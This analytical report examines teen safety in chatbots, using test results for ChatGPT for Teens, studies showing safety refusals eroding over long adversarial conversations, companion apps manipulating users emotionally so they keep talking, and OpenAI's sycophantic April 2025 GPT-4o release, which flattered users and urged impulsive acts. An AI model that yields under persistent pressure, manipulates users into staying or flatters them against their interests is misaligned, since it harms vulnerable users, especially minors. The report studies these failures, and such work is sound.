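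None of the accounts moved to the teen experience, even though ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was a minor and gave the correct age. The user's age had reached the model that writes the replies but had not changed the classification on which the protections depend. The Institute worries that a parent who saw such a reply would assume the teen protections were active.

In *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI responds that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. This is partly reasonable, since an adult might write as a child in a story or lend the account to a child for an afternoon. Seven days is also too short to show that the accounts would never have switched, and adults who imitate teenagers may not reproduce the patterns the predictor has learned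 to recognise.

But OpenAI concedes in its reply that a teenager who gives a false age can spend up to two weeks outside the teen experience, even if the age predictor works as intended. OpenAI says that users get added content protections during this time, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The Institute saw no sign of extra safeguards, but it was looking for a change during the week, so it would have missed protections that applied from the first day. A longer test would settle much of this. It could be quite simple, because ChatGPT's settings show whether it classes an account as under 18, and testers would not have to infer this from its answers.

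TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the Family Online Safety Institute, a separate organisation, tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls in November 2025 and found weaknesses in age assurance and slow enforcement.

### Teen protections that were on and did not work

In the Institute's tests, parental alerts failed even when ChatGPT knew the user's age and a parent had linked an account. The Institute opened more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent. Testers played four teenagers in crisis, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All four explicitly disclosed their problem within the first few exchanges. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but no alerts ever came.

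Alerts did arrive in the Institute's longer tests. Before the launch, one linked account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account produced two within an hour of the relevant conversations. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any one disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has spent months using ChatGPT for homework and then mentions suicide for the first time is no more likely to trigger an alert than one with a new account.

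OpenAI gave the Institute a simpler explanation, which it later added to its help pages: a parent's account and a teenager's have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The Institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation but does not say how many accounts were in each group. If ten had been linked for more than three hours, the test would cast serious doubt on OpenAI's explanation, but if only two had, it would show little.

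The Institute's own explanation also has a weak point, because the Institute dates one of the two later alerts to 28 August, three days after its post-launch testing began. Unless that account was already in use, it cannot have had weeks of sensitive history. The accounts that produced alerts were also on a paid plan, while the new ones were free, and this may have made a difference. It still seems clear that a parent who links an account during a crisis can't count on an alert that evening.

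The evidence on crisis referrals is stronger. Three psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts in advance and judged that 201 called for a crisis resource. The Institute ran all of these on linked accounts for 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| Responses to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
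| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in 26% of the cases that needed one, which is the Institute's headline figure of more than one in four. Before the launch the figure was 23%, so most of this weakness already existed. The difference is about six prompts, too few to show that teen mode made referrals worse overall. The fall in hotlines was larger, at about twenty prompts, but the change varied widely by topic. Hotlines fell from 63% to 3% of responses on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

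That unevenness may explain why OpenAI disagrees. It told Fried that its own, larger-scale data show an increase in the hotline resources that under-18 users saw during the same period. Both findings could be right, because the Institute's prompts cover a set list of conditions, and real teenagers may ask about them in different proportions. OpenAI's figure could also rise because more users saw hotlines they didn't need. The Institute found such unnecessary referrals for ADHD, where its experts judged that none of 30 prompts called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them.

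Other features were on but easy to avoid. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats open in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave it by deleting the tag "@study" from a message. When the Institute's testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that the exit is intentional, so the dispute is about what the control is for. Quiet Hours, which shut the app down, were harder to get around, but changing the device's time zone worked. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent almost 400 prompts over three hours, across several chats, never saw one.

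Several protections held. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay. It refused sexual roleplay just as firmly before ChatGPT for Teens launched, so those refusals can't be attributed to the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The Institute's clinical reviewers judged much of what it told teenagers in crisis to be sound. In the eating-disorder conversations, for example, it refused to name a minimum calorie count or help hide symptoms from a parent, and it urged the user to see a paediatrician. The testers also saw no advertising on free accounts for 13-year-olds.

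### Why accounts with the right age are not enough

Nearly all of the Institute's before-and-after figures come from accounts that gave an age under 18. They measure how well the teen protections work once they are on, not how often ChatGPT recognises teenagers who lied about their age. Suppose the example product's teen mode blocks 95% of unsuitable requests, but 30 of every 100 teenagers are in the adult version. A tester who opens only teen accounts will report 95%, though that rate doesn't apply to those 30 teenagers.

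OpenAI's own tests may have the same gap. The company has begun to publish under-18 evaluations of its models, and the areas it names are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content. Age detection is not among them. A model-level evaluation can hardly test it, because the age predictor uses weeks of account activity that a list of prompts does not contain.

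In the Institute's test, only the accounts for 19-year-olds could reveal protections that never switch on. A fuller test would open accounts with false adult ages, use them for longer than the two weeks OpenAI asks for, and record the day each one changed category. It would also need accounts used the way adults would use them, because otherwise a predictor that put everyone in teen mode would get a perfect score.

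As with Grok, the two failures need separate fixes. Even if a perfect age predictor placed a 13-year-old in the teen experience, the Institute's figures suggest that the product would still fail to give her about a quarter of the crisis referrals she needed.

### Stricter checks or safer defaults

The Institute wants OpenAI to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests confirm that its safety features work, and to treat users as underage unless they prove they are adults. This would largely stop teenagers from bypassing protections with a false birth date, but adults would have to show their face or an ID to get the ordinary product.

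TechRadar describes frustrated adults who worried that getting a mistaken restriction lifted would invade their privacy. OpenAI has tried to limit the intrusion. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. But the only way for users to stop having their habits analysed for signs of youth is to give Persona a selfie or ID, so they must give up one kind of privacy to protect another. NIST regards estimating age from a face as a possible way to control access without compromising privacy, since the software needs a photo but no name or document.

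The other objection is that shutting teenagers out of AI is itself a harm. OpenAI argues in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) that access to safe and trustworthy AI should be seen as a right, because AI will help people fulfil their potential and shape their future. The company also wants to "treat adults like adults" (*Our approach to age prediction*), and it sees age prediction as the way to do this while protecting the young. Tom Siegel, who heads the Institute, told Fried that what OpenAI announced in August could still lead the industry, but that the engineering had not kept up with the marketing.

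The main alternative to checking everyone's age is to use safer defaults. OpenAI promised this in *Building towards age prediction*, written before it introduced parental controls in September 2025, saying that when it was unsure of someone's age it would "take the safer route and default to the under-18 experience". It now seems to fall short of that promise, because a new user who claims to be an adult can have weaker protections for up to two weeks while waiting for an age prediction. Keeping the promise would put more adults in teen mode at first, and more of them would go through Persona's age check to get out.

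Much of this conflict would disappear if fewer protections depended on age. A suicidal adult needs a crisis line number as much as a suicidal teenager does, so OpenAI could require better referrals in every account with almost no downside. The ban on violent roleplay is harder to extend to adults because it would frustrate those who write fiction. Parental alerts can't become universal because they require a parent with a linked account, so they would still depend on identifying which users are children.

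## How features that prolong use weaken content limits

A content limit that applies to users of all ages still has to hold for as long as a person keeps talking. Long use gives the limit more chances to fail and can also make it fail at a higher rate.

### More replies, more chances of a harmful one

Call a message from the user and the reply to it a turn. Suppose that every reply has the same probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it. A single reply is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and n replies in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is harmful is the remainder:

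chance of at least one failure in n turns = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one in a thousand of the example product's replies is harmful, a user who asks 20 homework questions has about a 2% chance of getting one. A user who has 1,000 turns with a companion character has a 63% chance. At 35 turns a day, a user reaches 1,000 in a month. To bring the heavy user's risk down to 2%, the designers would have to cut the rate of harmful replies to about one in 50,000.

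As long as the risk is small, it is roughly n × p, so doubling the number of turns about doubles the risk. It levels off later only because the formula counts users who have had at least one harmful reply and ignores any further ones. The average number of harmful replies per user keeps growing in proportion to use and reaches three after 3,000 turns. Which figure matters depends on the harm. A single reply is enough to give someone the recipe for a poison, whereas each reply that encourages a user to skip meals probably adds to the damage.

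The formula also assumes that failures are independent and that everyone faces the same rate. Suppose a tenth of users write in a way that gets a harmful reply on 1% of turns, and the filter never fails for anyone else. The average rate is still one in a thousand. But after 1,000 turns, only 10% of users have had a harmful reply, rather than the 63% the formula gives, and those users have had about ten each. An assessor who knows only the average rate can't tell which of these two patterns a product has.

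### How limits weaken within a conversation

A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, so anything either side has written can influence the next reply, including a small concession that a companion character made ten minutes ago. In role-play, a refusal would also break the story. And a model that tends to agree with its user has more of the user's opinions to agree with as the conversation goes on. In long conversations, Grok's companion for children drifted into the voices of the adult characters.

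Even a slow rise in the failure rate can make a harmful reply much more likely over a long conversation. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points each turn. At turn 100 the rate is about 1.1%, but the chance of at least one harmful reply by then is about 45%. If the rate had stayed at 0.1%, that chance would be under 10%.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline over much longer conversations than most safety tests use. They took three models that anyone can download and had a second copy of each play a user who never gives up. Each conversation opened with a harmful request, either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for help with building a weapon, and the user pursued it for up to 51 replies. Llama Guard 4, a separate program, labelled every reply safe or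 unsafe. For the first six replies, each side produced two alternative messages at each step, and the researchers followed every resulting conversation. For longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

| Share of replies labelled safe | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
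| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 percentage points over the first six replies and another 18 over the next 45. The usual one-turn test would have revealed almost none of this drop, but six turns would have been enough to reveal most of it.

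By Llama Guard's labels, the simulated user's messages generally became milder as the replies got worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation was affecting the models and that growing pressure from the user doesn't fully explain the decline. But a mild message can still ask for the next step of something dangerous, and Llama Guard may judge a reply more harshly when it follows an ugly conversation. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline, because repeated requests and earlier concessions built up as the conversations got longer. Their simulated user was also relentless, so the results probably apply better to a teenager who asks for the same forbidden thing every evening than to one who chats about school.

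A model can stop refusing much sooner than this. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user had said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. When a conversation had begun safely, follow-up questions that drew a social comparison got an unsafe reply 80% of the time, compared with 22% for questions about pharmacies or obtaining a drug.

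At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of these conversations. The simple formula predicts 60% if the first-turn rate stays constant for three turns, which is too low because the rate rose. Using each turn's actual rate but still assuming independence gives 87%, which is too high because failures clustered in the same models and conversations.

First-turn scores also ranked models badly. One model gave unsafe first replies less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that started safely later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Overall, about 97% of its conversations failed at some point, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4 Mini, so a company choosing between the two based on first replies would have picked the less safe model.

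Longer conversations do not always make a model worse. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested how accurately three models answered yes-or-no questions as conversations grew, and most of the effects it found were neutral or beneficial. The worrying combination, in which a model became less accurate and also said "I don't know" less often, appeared only when the conversation contained misleading material. Answering accurately is different from refusing a harmful request, but the result suggests that the content of a long conversation matters more than its length.

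Starting a new conversation should clear the old content, unless the product has a memory. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective paper without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that a system may store something from one session and later reuse it as if it were legitimate knowledge. A companion that remembers last week's story could carry the concessions it made then into today's chat.

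### Features that keep people talking

Engagement features prolong use in different ways. Streaks and notifications mainly add conversations, relationship levels reward total use, and appeals not to leave lengthen the current conversation. If every conversation starts afresh, extra visits add turns without raising the failure rate, but an extra half-hour at the end of a long conversation adds turns when the limits may be weakest.

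Characters in companion apps commonly appeal to users not to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user by the arm.

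PolyBuzz did this in 59% of its answers, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Flourish's result matters more than either average because it shows that a companion app can let users leave without doing this.

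To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random. After a plain farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it had one more thing to say, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four appeals to stay kept people for an average of 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement can only refer to messages, since the time rose about sixfold.

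The hint kept people talking by making them curious. In a follow-up experiment, it raised curiosity but not enjoyment. It did not need a long relationship, since it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Many people kept answering out of politeness. Among 250 people who wrote back after one of the appeals, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

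In another experiment, people read such an exchange and said how they would react. Clingy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others, but the hint about one more thing did not. A company that watches only cancellations and complaints would therefore drop those replies and keep the hint, which is the most effective appeal.

An extra 82 seconds per session can add up. If a user of the example product says goodbye every evening for 60 days and sends 3.4 extra messages each time, that adds about 200 turns. At one harmful reply in a thousand, those turns alone carry an 18% chance of at least one harmful reply. The experiment covered a single paid session, so we don't know from it whether the trick keeps working for two months or wears off in a week. Its figures also don't apply to streaks and notifications, which act when the user is away from the app.

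In De Freitas and colleagues' pre-study of real conversations with three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye. The share exceeded half among some of the longest ones. Appeals to stay, made as users leave, can therefore fall most often on people who have already talked for a long time. Designers could remove these appeals and also clear the context after a break. If the context raised the failure rate, clearing it should return the rate to its starting level, but users who value a companion's memory would lose that memory.

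### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Training can also make a model too agreeable before any conversation begins, if it rewards whatever users like. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was markedly sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

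The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

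An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the existing signals score a frank reply 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three new signals favours the flattering reply by 4 points. The frank reply still leads by 6 points with any one new signal and by 2 with any two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 2. Each new signal shifts the scores by the same amount, but the model's behaviour changes only when all three are present, so someone who tested the changes singly or in pairs would have approved all of them.

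Before release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, and they seemed to like it. Staff experts who talked to the model did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

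OpenAI then decided to release the model because its metrics were good, despite a few experts' unease, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday there was clearly a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

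The company promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a flawed personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected it to be minor.

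This is a clearer example of tolerable parts combining badly than most scandals. Each change looked like an improvement, no attacker was involved, and the people responsible examined the combined model before releasing it. By contrast, Grok's undressing of people in photographs was intolerable on its own, and weak age checks are a recognised fault.

The A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so it favored much the same behavior as the new training signal. If people like flattery, training on that signal makes the model flatter them, and the flattery then improves the model's test results. Because the test shared this weakness with the training, it was not an independent barrier.

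This explanation warrants caution. OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no results for each change on its own, so the thumbs-up signal may have caused most of the sycophancy. A company may also find it easier to admit to an unlucky combination than to one bad idea. Testing the finished model directly for sycophancy might have been enough to catch the problem, even if OpenAI didn't understand how the changes combined.

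### The Character.AI case

A reviewer can recognise flattery in a single reply, but some harm may arise only from many replies together. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the same reassurance could make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. They present this as an illustration and don't claim that it happens in every system.

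In 2024, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after reportedly forming an attachment over several months to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida court. According to Salmani and Lewis's summary, she alleged that the chatbot failed to redirect conversations about suicide and sometimes reinforced them. If so, some replies were unacceptable in themselves. But an attachment that deepens over months could harm a vulnerable child even if a reviewer would have approved every reply.

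The court never decided what happened. Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that the judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She held that the app was a product for the purposes of design-defect claims, such as the alleged lack of age verification. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the plaintiffs permanently dismissed the case on 15 October. As of late October, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

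Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). On 2 December it named a winning bidder for the app, which it expects to keep running under the new owner (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). State regulators are opposing the deal ahead of a court hearing this month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026).

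### Whether long use causes distress or follows from it

People who are already unhappy may talk to chatbots more. Long use would then be a sign of distress, and shortening conversations would remove a comfort without treating the cause.

The best long-term survey gives this objection some support. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both directions are therefore plausible, and the better measure favours the objection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory.

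Randomized trials are better at separating cause from effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for 306 ChatGPT users for two weeks and for another 319 for one day. Compared with the one-day block, the two-week block reduced loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and led people to see others in person more often. It did not significantly change their mood or wider well-being. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

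That trial suggests that AI use can cause some loneliness, but it is weak evidence about AI companions because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The size of the effect did not depend on how much time participants usually spent with AI each day, which counts against the view that minutes of use cause the harm. People who had had their accounts for longer benefited more from the break.

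Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or in one of two voice styles, and for personal or other kinds of conversation. They found no significant effects of these differences on loneliness, dependence or time with other people. The trial did not vary the amount of use. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites longitudinal experimental work that linked heavier use to more loneliness and dependence, but distress could explain that association equally well.

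AI companions also do some good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which they temporarily relieved loneliness, and did more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. In one study, texting daily with another person helped more than using a companion.

But even if distress is the only reason some people talk for longer, the problem with content limits remains, and it may be worse. Suppose that 5% of the example product's users are in distress and have 500 turns a month, while everyone else has 50. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, 39% of the distressed users get at least one harmful reply in a month, compared with 5% of the others. Distressed users are then about 30% of the people who get a harmful reply, despite being only 5% of all users, and such a reply would probably hurt them most. This calculation assumes a constant failure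 rate, so if limits also weaken in long conversations, the distressed users' share is higher still.

The objection matters more when choosing a fix. Removing streaks will do little for someone who comes back every night because she is lonely. The content limits have to hold for her at turn 500, and a designer can only check this by testing conversations that long.

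## The arithmetic of combined gaps

Testing each protection separately produces several failure rates, and an assessor has to combine these rates to judge the whole product. The right calculation depends on how the protections are arranged and whether they tend to fail together.

### Barriers in a row

Suppose a harmful request has to get past three barriers, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, then of every 1,000 requests the first barrier lets 100 through, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through one. The chance that all three fail is the product of their failure rates:

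chance that all fail = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Layered protection is attractive because three mediocre barriers seem to equal one excellent barrier. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same calculation to AI safety techniques and examines whether those techniques fail under the same conditions.

Rausand explains in *Common Cause Failures* that failures are independent if knowing that one barrier has failed doesn't change the probability that another has. Testing each barrier on its own can't establish this. If three barriers each fail on 10% of requests, the rate at which all three fail together could be anywhere from zero, if no request gets past all three, to 10%, if the same requests get past every one. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for AI safeguards, proves more generally that barriers cannot all fail together more often than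 the best of them fails alone.

Multiplying conditional miss rates gives the joint failure rate whether or not the failures are independent. The assessor measures how often the second barrier misses requests that got past the first, and how often the third misses requests that got past both. Suppose each barrier misses 10% of requests when tested alone, but these conditional rates are 30% and 50%. The joint failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5%, which is fifteen times the 0.1% calculated by assuming independence.

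Barriers can fail together without sharing any parts, because some requests are hard for all of them. Suppose nine in ten harmful requests are plainly worded, and each barrier misses 1% of these. The rest are disguised, and each barrier misses 91% of them. Each barrier still misses 10% of harmful requests on average, but about 7.5% get past all three, nearly all of them disguised. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's similar finding about software, that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

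Dependence can also make joint failures rarer. If designers train a second filter on what the first one misses, the two may fail together less often than the product of their failure rates.

### How a small shared cause dominates

The most common way to put a number on common-cause failure is the beta-factor model. It divides each barrier's failures into those with a cause of their own and those from a shared cause that disables every barrier at once. Beta (β) is the fraction of a barrier's failures that come from the shared cause. If each of n barriers fails with probability q, then approximately:

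chance that all n fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

The term βq is the shared cause, and it does not shrink as n grows. With barriers that each miss 10%, the formula gives these joint failure rates:

| Number of barriers | β = 0 (independent) | β = 1% | β = 5% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.40% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.59% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% | 1.01% |

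If three barriers each fail 10% of the time, and one failure in twenty comes from a cause they all share, all three fail together 0.59% of the time. That is almost six times the rate expected if their failures were independent, and the shared cause accounts for about 85% of these joint failures. Adding a fourth barrier exposed to the same cause would barely help. Halving the failures specific to each barrier would reduce the joint rate to 0.51%, while halving the shared failures would reduce it to 0.34%.

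Eslamimehr derives a similar floor. If a shared event that could disable every barrier has a probability of one in 1,000, no number of extra barriers can guarantee a joint failure rate of one in 10,000. Designers would have to make the shared event rarer, for example by using filters from different companies with different training data. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time, they fail together 1% + 9% × ρ of the time, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.1, which many people would call weak, nearly doubles the joint rate, from 1% to 1.9%.

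Estimating beta is harder than using it. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions about factors such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. According to Rausand, the answers lead to a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that finally act, such as valves, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that connects them. These ranges are for industrial equipment and may not fit chatbots. Rausand's advice on finding what could make several barriers fail together does carry over, which is mostly to search for similarities between them, such as the same software, staff or procedures.

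The beta-factor model assumes that each failure affects either one barrier or all of them, so it can't describe the example product. The product's output filter and feed check share a classifier that the third barrier, the chatbot's own refusal to write the content, does not use. If the filter and feed check always fail together, the product effectively has two barriers and a joint failure rate of 1%, rather than three barriers and 0.1%.

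The model can also hide the benefit of a repair, because it usually holds a barrier's total failure rate constant. Reducing beta from 10% to 5% then raises the barrier's separate failures from 9% to 9.5% of requests, as if removing a shared fault had created new separate ones. The C-factor model instead defines shared failures as a fraction of the separate ones, so reducing the shared failures lowers the total.

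Joint failures are rare, so engineers seldom have enough data to estimate beta well. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in digital control systems, where operational data on shared failures are scarce. A chatbot company can gather such data more easily by running every filter on every test request, including requests that an earlier filter has already blocked, and counting how often they all miss.

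### A week of exposures in the example product

Multiplying failure rates works for barriers that every request meets in turn. In the example product, each teenager uses either adult mode or teen mode, so an assessor has to calculate the exposures in each mode and add them.

Suppose 1,000,000 teenagers use the product in a week and the age check wrongly puts 10% of them in adult mode. In each mode, 5% of teenagers ask once for restricted content. Adult mode fulfills 60% of these requests, and teen mode fulfills 2%.

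| | Adult mode | Teen mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Requests for restricted content | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| Exposures | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |

The tenth of teenagers mistakenly placed in adult mode account for 77% of the exposures. Halving the age error to 5% leaves 2,450 exposures, 1,500 in adult mode and 950 in teen mode. Halving teen mode's failure rate to 1% leaves 3,450. Even a perfect teen mode would prevent only 900 exposures, fewer than the 1,450 prevented by halving the age error.

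This order of priorities would change if the age error fell below about 3%. Teen mode would then become the larger source of exposures, and the company should give more attention to its content limits. An assessor therefore has to repeat the calculation after each major repair. The calculation also doesn't account for how difficult each repair is, and halving an age error may be much harder than halving a filter's failure rate.

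The least convincing assumption is that both groups of teenagers ask for restricted content equally often, since some lie about their age to get it. If 15% of those in adult mode ask for it, rather than 5%, adult mode produces 9,000 exposures and the total rises to 9,900. An assessor who measured only the average age error and request rate would miss this link between lying about age and requesting restricted content.

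### When users share the output

Now suppose users post 1% of these outputs to the public feed, and each post reaches 1,000 viewers. The 3,900 outputs lead to 39 posts and 39,000 views, ten times the number of direct exposures. Thirty of the posts come from teenagers in adult mode and nine from teenagers in teen mode.

Sharing changes which harm is largest. Without it, the direct exposures in adult mode came first, at 3,000. With it, even the nine posts from teen mode produce three times as many views as that. The order of repairs also changes:

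| Repair | Prevented without sharing | Prevented with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the age error | 1,450 | 15,950 |
| Halve teen mode's failure rate | 450 | 4,950 |
| Halve the share of outputs that users post | 0 | 19,500 |

Sharing makes both older repairs eleven times as beneficial, because an output that the product never creates can't reach the feed either. But restricting sharing now prevents the most exposures, and a team that counted only private replies would have seen no point in it.

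This ranking treats a glance at a post as equal to receiving the content directly. Each output leads to ten views on average, so the direct exposures do more harm in total if a view does less than a tenth as much harm as a direct exposure. Some viewers will also be adults, and if only one in ten is a teenager, the feed adds 3,900 exposures of teenagers, as many as there are direct ones. An assessor should report the two counts separately before giving either more weight.

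### Two ways to measure an interaction

These totals don't show whether the gaps make one another worse. Epidemiologists have studied the same question about causes of disease for decades, because two causes often occur in the same person. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) sets out the standard measures, which compare the rates of harm with neither cause, with each cause alone, and with both.

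Suppose that a product harms 1 user in 1,000 with neither of two gaps, 3 with only gap A, 4 with only gap B, and 20 with both. On the additive scale, gap A alone adds 2 cases to the background of 1 and gap B alone adds 3, so if the effects simply added up there would be 6 cases. The interaction is the 14 cases above that:

additive contrast = both − A only − B only + neither = 20 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 14

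On the multiplicative scale, gap A triples the background rate and gap B quadruples it. Multiplying these effects predicts 12 cases, and the interaction is the ratio of the actual rate to the prediction:

multiplicative ratio = (both × neither) ÷ (A only × B only) = 20 ÷ 12 = about 1.7

There is no interaction on the additive scale when the contrast is zero, or on the multiplicative scale when the ratio is one. Here, by both measures, the gaps do more harm together than expected from their separate effects.

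If the rate with both gaps were 10 instead of 20, it would be higher than the 6 that adding predicts but lower than the 12 that multiplying predicts, so the two measures would give opposite results. VanderWeele and Knol give a real example from a 1986 study of lung cancer, in which the risk per 1,000 people was 1.1 for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 9.5 for smokers without it, 6.7 for non-smokers with it, and 45 for smokers with it. Adding the separate effects predicts about 15 cases per 1,000 for smokers with asbestos exposure, and multiplying them predicts about 58. The joint effect of smoking and asbestos is therefore stronger than expected on the additive scale and weaker than expected on the multiplicative scale.

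The claim that the gaps compound can therefore be true on one scale and false on the other. If two gaps each do some harm on their own, they must interact on at least one scale, so finding an interaction on some scale shows only that both gaps matter. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting the interaction on both scales, preferably with the four rates.

The example product contains several kinds of interaction. In this table all rates are per 1,000 users, teenagers or requests:

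| Pair of gaps or causes | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Additive contrast | Multiplicative ratio |
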